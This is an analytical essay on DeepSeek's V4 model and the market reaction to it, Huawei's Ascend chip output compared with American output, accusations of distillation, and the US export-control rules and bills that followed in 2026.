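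The US bank JPMorgan told clients on 26 April that investors had overreacted by selling Zhipu and MiniMax. Wallstreetcn's *DeepSeek 'Shocks' Knowledge Atlas and MINIMAX-W, but JPMorgan Argues* (2026) summarises the note. JPMorgan's analysts had considered V4 the biggest competitive threat to the two companies in April and May. They now thought the model would help both companies, because it proved that Huawei's chips could serve a very large model. Both had more demand than they could serve, and more chips would let them turn that demand into revenue.

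The analysts also argued that V4 was neither much cheaper nor better than its rivals. V4-Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens and Zhipu's GLM-5.1 cost $3.50. In LMArena's coding ranking, which is based on users' votes between pairs of anonymous models, GLM-5.1 came fifth with 1,534 points and V4-Pro fourteenth with 1,456. On the usual scale for such ratings, the chance of the higher-rated model winning a vote is

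1/(1 + 10^(−78/400)) ≈ 61%.

So users would prefer GLM-5.1 in about three out of five votes. Guosen's analysts cited the same fourteenth-place ranking but presented V4 as matching the world's best closed models.

JPMorgan's price comparison was less reassuring than it looked, because the much cheaper V4-Flash was the more obvious threat to rivals' prices and DeepSeek had cut V4-Pro's price to a quarter of its launch level by early August. The promised relief from more Chinese chips was also slow to arrive.

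The analysts kept their "overweight" ratings, meaning they expected the shares to do better than average. Their target prices, HK$950 for Knowledge Atlas and HK$1,100 for MiniMax, were based on 30 times the profits they expected in 2030. MiniMax's revenue grew 158.9% in 2025 to $79 million, and it would have to keep growing at about that rate for five years to reach the $9.1 billion JPMorgan expected in 2030. When so much of a company's value depends on distant profits, a small change in expected competition can justify a large change in price. A 9% fall could therefore have been reasonable even if V4 did no damage to MiniMax's sales that year.

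Chip orders were a better reason for optimism about Huawei's suppliers than V4's test scores. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had placed large orders for Huawei's new chips to offer V4, and those orders help justify the rise in SMIC's shares. But The Information had reported them three weeks before the release, so they were not news on 24 April.

Chinese chips were in demand for reasons besides V4. TrendForce expected them to take nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026, citing government encouragement and better domestic manufacturing. American chips were so hard to obtain that Chinese cloud companies would probably have bought large numbers of Ascends to run other models even if DeepSeek had never released V4.

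## What the episode was taken to show about export controls

Both sides of the American debate over chip sales to China could use V4 as evidence. Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, loses sales because of the export controls, argued that they were pushing Chinese labs towards Huawei and would end American dominance in the software that AI developers use. Supporters of the controls could point to a model that was late, short of computing power and months behind its American rivals.

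### Huang's case against the controls

Huang's argument, which he set out in his April interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, starts from the claim that China already has enough computing power. He said Chinese factories can make plenty of 7-nanometre chips, which he put on a par with Nvidia's Hopper generation, and that China has enough spare electricity to make up for weaker chips by using more of them. If he is right, the controls determine whose chips China uses but can't stop it from building powerful models.

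By Huang's estimate, half the world's AI developers are in China, and Chinese labs publish more open models than anyone else. As long as these developers work on Nvidia's chips, their models will run best on those chips wherever people download them. If they move to Huawei's chips, the best free models available to customers in India, Africa and the Middle East may run best on Chinese hardware. Huang thought something similar had already happened in telecommunications, where he blamed American policy for the decline of the US industry.

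In May, after V4's release, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said Huawei was "flourishing in our absence" and exporting its technology, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China* reports that he also said Nvidia had no share of the Chinese market and that US policy had "already largely backfired".

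Patel doubted that developers get locked in so easily. He said that Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and that years of selling good phones and electric cars in China did not stop Chinese firms from making their own. Huang replied that computing platforms are much harder to leave than car brands, citing x86 and Arm, two processor designs that have kept their customers for decades. Patel also asked why China would want Nvidia's chips if it could replace them. Huang said customers without a better choice take the one they have, which seems to concede that the controls leave China with worse chips.

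V4 is evidence against Huang's starting point. DeepSeek limited V4-Pro's service at launch because it lacked high-end chips, and in August it was still using prices to ration capacity. Huang himself told Patel that the United States had 100 times as much computing power as anywhere else.

The evidence on lock-in is mixed. V4 ran well on Nvidia's chips from the first day, and DeepSeek's own December figures showed the Ascend 950DT well behind a rival chip that was probably a Blackwell. So preparing a model first for Huawei did not put American hardware at a disadvantage. But DeepSeek also published tools that let developers run the same models on either make of chip. Trivium China's *DeepSeek’s latest model underwhelms* (2026), a note from a firm that researches Chinese policy, called DeepSeek's open research "a playbook" for other Chinese labs that want to switch from Nvidia. This loosens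 Nvidia's hold on developers, as Huang feared, but it does not give Huawei a similar hold, because labs that can switch easily could also return to Nvidia.

It is also unclear how much of the move to Huawei the controls caused, since nobody knows what DeepSeek would have done without them. DeepSeek could not legally buy Blackwells in China, and that surely mattered. But Washington had allowed case-by-case sales of the H200 since January, and Chinese officials told companies not to buy it unless necessary, so Beijing was partly responsible for Nvidia's lack of orders in China. Huang could reasonably answer that Beijing had learned from years of American restrictions not to rely on American suppliers.

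### The case that the controls work

The case for the controls requires only that China builds good models later or can run fewer copies of them. Patel's example was Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software. Because Anthropic got there first, it could give American companies time to fix the flaws before releasing the model. Patel argued that a Chinese lab with more chips might have reached that point earlier. He also argued that the number of copies matters, because a million automated hackers are more dangerous than a thousand.

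Huang answered that AI is not a weapon like enriched uranium, and that the United States could stay ahead while still selling chips. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, saw no sign in the first half of the interview that Huang considered Nvidia more than an ordinary hardware business. Much of the dispute depends on whether advanced models are dangerous. An eight-month delay is worth a lot of lost chip sales if they are, but perhaps none if they are ordinary products.

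ChinaTalk gave the bleakest reading of V4 for China, concluding that DeepSeek had still needed Nvidia's chips for training and that its shortage of computing power "probably demonstrates" that Chinese models will fall further and further behind. American labs were moving to Blackwell and then its successor, Rubin, while DeepSeek had to hope that Huawei could make enough Ascend 950s.

The shortage is not seriously in doubt, but V4 is weaker evidence for the rest of this interpretation. CAISI estimated that V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models. That was roughly the usual lag for Chinese models, so it fits a steady gap better than a widening one.

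Chips are only one cause of the gap. ChinaTalk itself describes Chinese AI funding as orders of magnitude smaller than American funding. Gulf investors, for example, had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Zhipu, compared with about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. DeepSeek had also chosen research over building a business and, according to ChinaTalk, lost money and staff as a result. A Chinese lab with a small fraction of its rivals' money would probably trail them even if it could buy any chip it wanted.

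V4's delay is also ambiguous evidence about the export controls. According to ChinaTalk, pressure on DeepSeek to show that Chinese chips were viable probably led to the failed training run that set the model back by months. It says other Chinese labs avoided such a delay by using smuggled Nvidia chips or renting them abroad. If so, the episode shows how hard it was to stop using Nvidia chips in 2025, but also that labs could avoid the difficulty by getting around the controls.

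If DeepSeek trained V4-Flash on Blackwells, as the traces in its weights suggest, it got around the export controls. Hawks in Washington concluded from such cases that the controls needed fewer loopholes. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that Washington could not claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China exploits. V4 gives this view some support, but if DeepSeek evaded the controls, the model is a poor test of what strict controls would achieve.

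Trivium China's summary that scarcity pushed DeepSeek to get more out of its chips, but also limited how far the company could go, seems about right. The controls could be slowing Chinese labs now while helping Huawei become a stronger competitor later. V4 provides fairly good evidence of the first effect but only early signs of the second, such as Huawei's decision to offer the 950 through its cloud outside China.

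### A year of Huawei chips and a week of American ones

ChinaTalk claimed that Huawei's planned 750,000 Ascend 950PRs equalled one week of American chip production, adjusted for quality. It showed no working, but published figures put the claim in the right range. By FP8 speed, those chips are worth about 167,000 B200s, which as a weekly output would be 8.7 million a year. In February, Nvidia forecast revenue of $78 billion for the next quarter, or $6 billion a week. Spread over 167,000 chips, that is about $36,000 each, within the $30,000 to $40,000 that Huang said in 2024 a Blackwell chip would cost. Some of Nvidia's revenue comes from networking and other products, but this estimate also leaves out chips from AMD, Google and Amazon.

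The answer depends somewhat on how one measures quality:

| Basis of comparison | One Ascend chip relative to a B200 | 750,000 Ascends, in B200s | Weeks of American output |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 speed | 22% | 167,000 | 1.0 |
| Memory speed | 20% | 150,000 | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek's estimated revenue per card | 37% | 278,000 | 1.7 |

The last row is the least certain because it uses the 950DT instead of the 950PR and is based on the assumption that the rival chip DeepSeek left unnamed was a B200.

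"American" here means designed by American companies, since TSMC manufactures most of these chips in Taiwan. The comparison covers only one Huawei product, leaving out the older 910C and chips from Cambricon and other Chinese firms. Patel cited estimates that China could produce about a tenth of America's computing power, a far smaller gap than ChinaTalk's 52 to 1. Huang told him, without giving a source, that Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips. Even two million chips as fast as the 950PR would provide less computing power than three weeks of American output.

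The comparison is therefore useful as a rough guide, and it suggests that the worldwide spread of Huawei hardware that Huang fears is still a distant prospect, because Huawei would first have to meet demand at home. It is weaker evidence about the ban on selling Nvidia's chips, because Huawei's low output has more to do with separate controls on chipmaking machines. China cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. The two sets of controls depend on each other, since a ban on chip sales achieves little if the buyer can make its own.

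### The distillation accusations

American labs also accused DeepSeek of distillation, or training on their models' answers, which doesn't require smuggled hardware. OpenAI made this accusation after R1's release in January 2025 and repeated it on 12 February 2026 in a memo to the House committee on China. It also said in the memo that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had been used to get around its access restrictions.

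On 23 February, the same day that the American official accused DeepSeek of training on Blackwells, Anthropic said DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed just over 150,000 of those, about 1%, to DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers against set criteria, both useful for reinforcement learning.

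DeepSeek is not known to have replied to either accusation, though it did address the earlier one in September 2025, when *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1. The company said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

Neither company showed that V4 contains copied material. If each exchange ran to 10,000 tokens, the 150,000 that Anthropic described would total 1.5 billion tokens, or about 1/22,000 of V4-Pro's pre-training data. But post-training needs far less data than pre-training. The Shenzhen team's second training stage used only about 10,000 worked examples, so 150,000 well-chosen exchanges could have improved a model noticeably.

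The accusations bear on the debate over chips because they offer another explanation for DeepSeek's progress. If DeepSeek stayed within months of the frontier partly by copying, its success with limited hardware is weaker evidence that the controls don't matter. Anthropic, which supports export controls, added that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips. That is true of the training, but collecting another model's answers takes only accounts and money. Chip controls are a clumsy way to stop distillation, and the labs can do more by detecting and closing the accounts. The White House made a similar accusation against China the day before V4's release.

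### What Washington and Beijing did after February

The H200 policy of January 2026, under which licences were decided case by case, was still in place in December. Huang said in May that China no longer needed Nvidia's chips because it had "all the chips they need". DeepSeek's pricing that summer suggests otherwise, but his remark fits Beijing's preference for domestic suppliers. By September the controls were part of wider relations between the two governments. Senate Democrats pressed President Trump over them during his meeting with Xi Jinping, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

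The American changes after February mostly concerned Chinese companies' access to chips outside China. In guidance dated 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) set out the licence requirement for advanced chips going to any firm with its headquarters or parent company in China, even if the firm is outside China. The requirement dated from November 2023, but it had become uncertain after officials moved part of it into the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration declined to enforce.

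The guidance covered buying chips, but a Chinese company could still rent them from a foreign data centre. The Commerce Department addressed this in November with an interim rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that supplies a "significant" amount of computing to Chinese companies. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. Because officials saw a high risk of smuggling in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, the rule also requires licences for chips going to those countries, unless the recipient is an American company.

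The rule took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Inquisitr mistook that grace period for the start of the rule in *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026).

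"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million at one data centre or a group of linked ones. A B200 performs 4,500 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its score is 4,500 × 8 = 36,000. The limit therefore equals about 333 B200s. DeepSeek's V3 cluster of 2,048 H800s would have had a score about 2.7 times the limit.

A lab like DeepSeek could still train a model like V4-Flash abroad without reaching the limit, but training a larger one would be impractical. If 333 B200s ran as efficiently as the chips that trained V3, at about 17% of their FP8 speed, they could finish V4-Flash's pre-training in roughly 110 days and V4-Pro's in about 430. The lab could also rent from several unconnected data centres, which would be of little use for one big training run but fine for serving customers.

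The rule grew out of a different case, that of Megaspeed. According to McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips without a licence because on paper it was a Singaporean company. McGuire, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the new rule a positive step. He slightly overstated its effect when he wrote that it "prohibited" China from renting large quantities of chips, because officials will still consider licences case by case. Commerce's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which is unusual for an export control. The announcement came weeks before insiders publicly accused Commerce's leaders of obstructing smuggling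 cases.

Congress was meanwhile preparing three measures of its own:

| Bill | Main effect |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bars sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months |
| MATCH Act | Tightens controls on chipmaking equipment, including a ban on exporting immersion lithography machines made by the Dutch company ASML |
| Chip Security Act | Requires ways to verify where exported chips are |

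In July, lawmakers moved to attach all three measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The smuggling allegations around Nvidia then improved the measures' chances, according to Reuters (2026, *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*). Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to them on 3 December (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). McGuire expected Congress to pass the measures by the end of the year, but on 5 December they were not yet law.

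The AI Overwatch Act would mostly write existing policy into law, since officials already refused to license Blackwells for China, and H200 sales could continue. The MATCH Act would matter more to Huawei because China's chipmakers need the immersion machines, the most advanced lithography equipment the country can still buy, to expand production of chips like the Ascend.

DeepSeek played at most a background role in these decisions. The January rule came before the V4 reports, and its preamble does not mention the company. Commerce's announcement of the November rule does not mention it either. Nor does John Moolenaar's statement welcoming that rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), although he had written to Commerce about DeepSeek in January. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, almost a year before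 V4. The only proposal that targeted DeepSeek by name was to add it to the Entity List. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s Huang warns DeepSeek running on Huawei chips would be ‘horrible’* reported that lawmakers were pushing for this in April, but the Commerce Department had not done it by early December.
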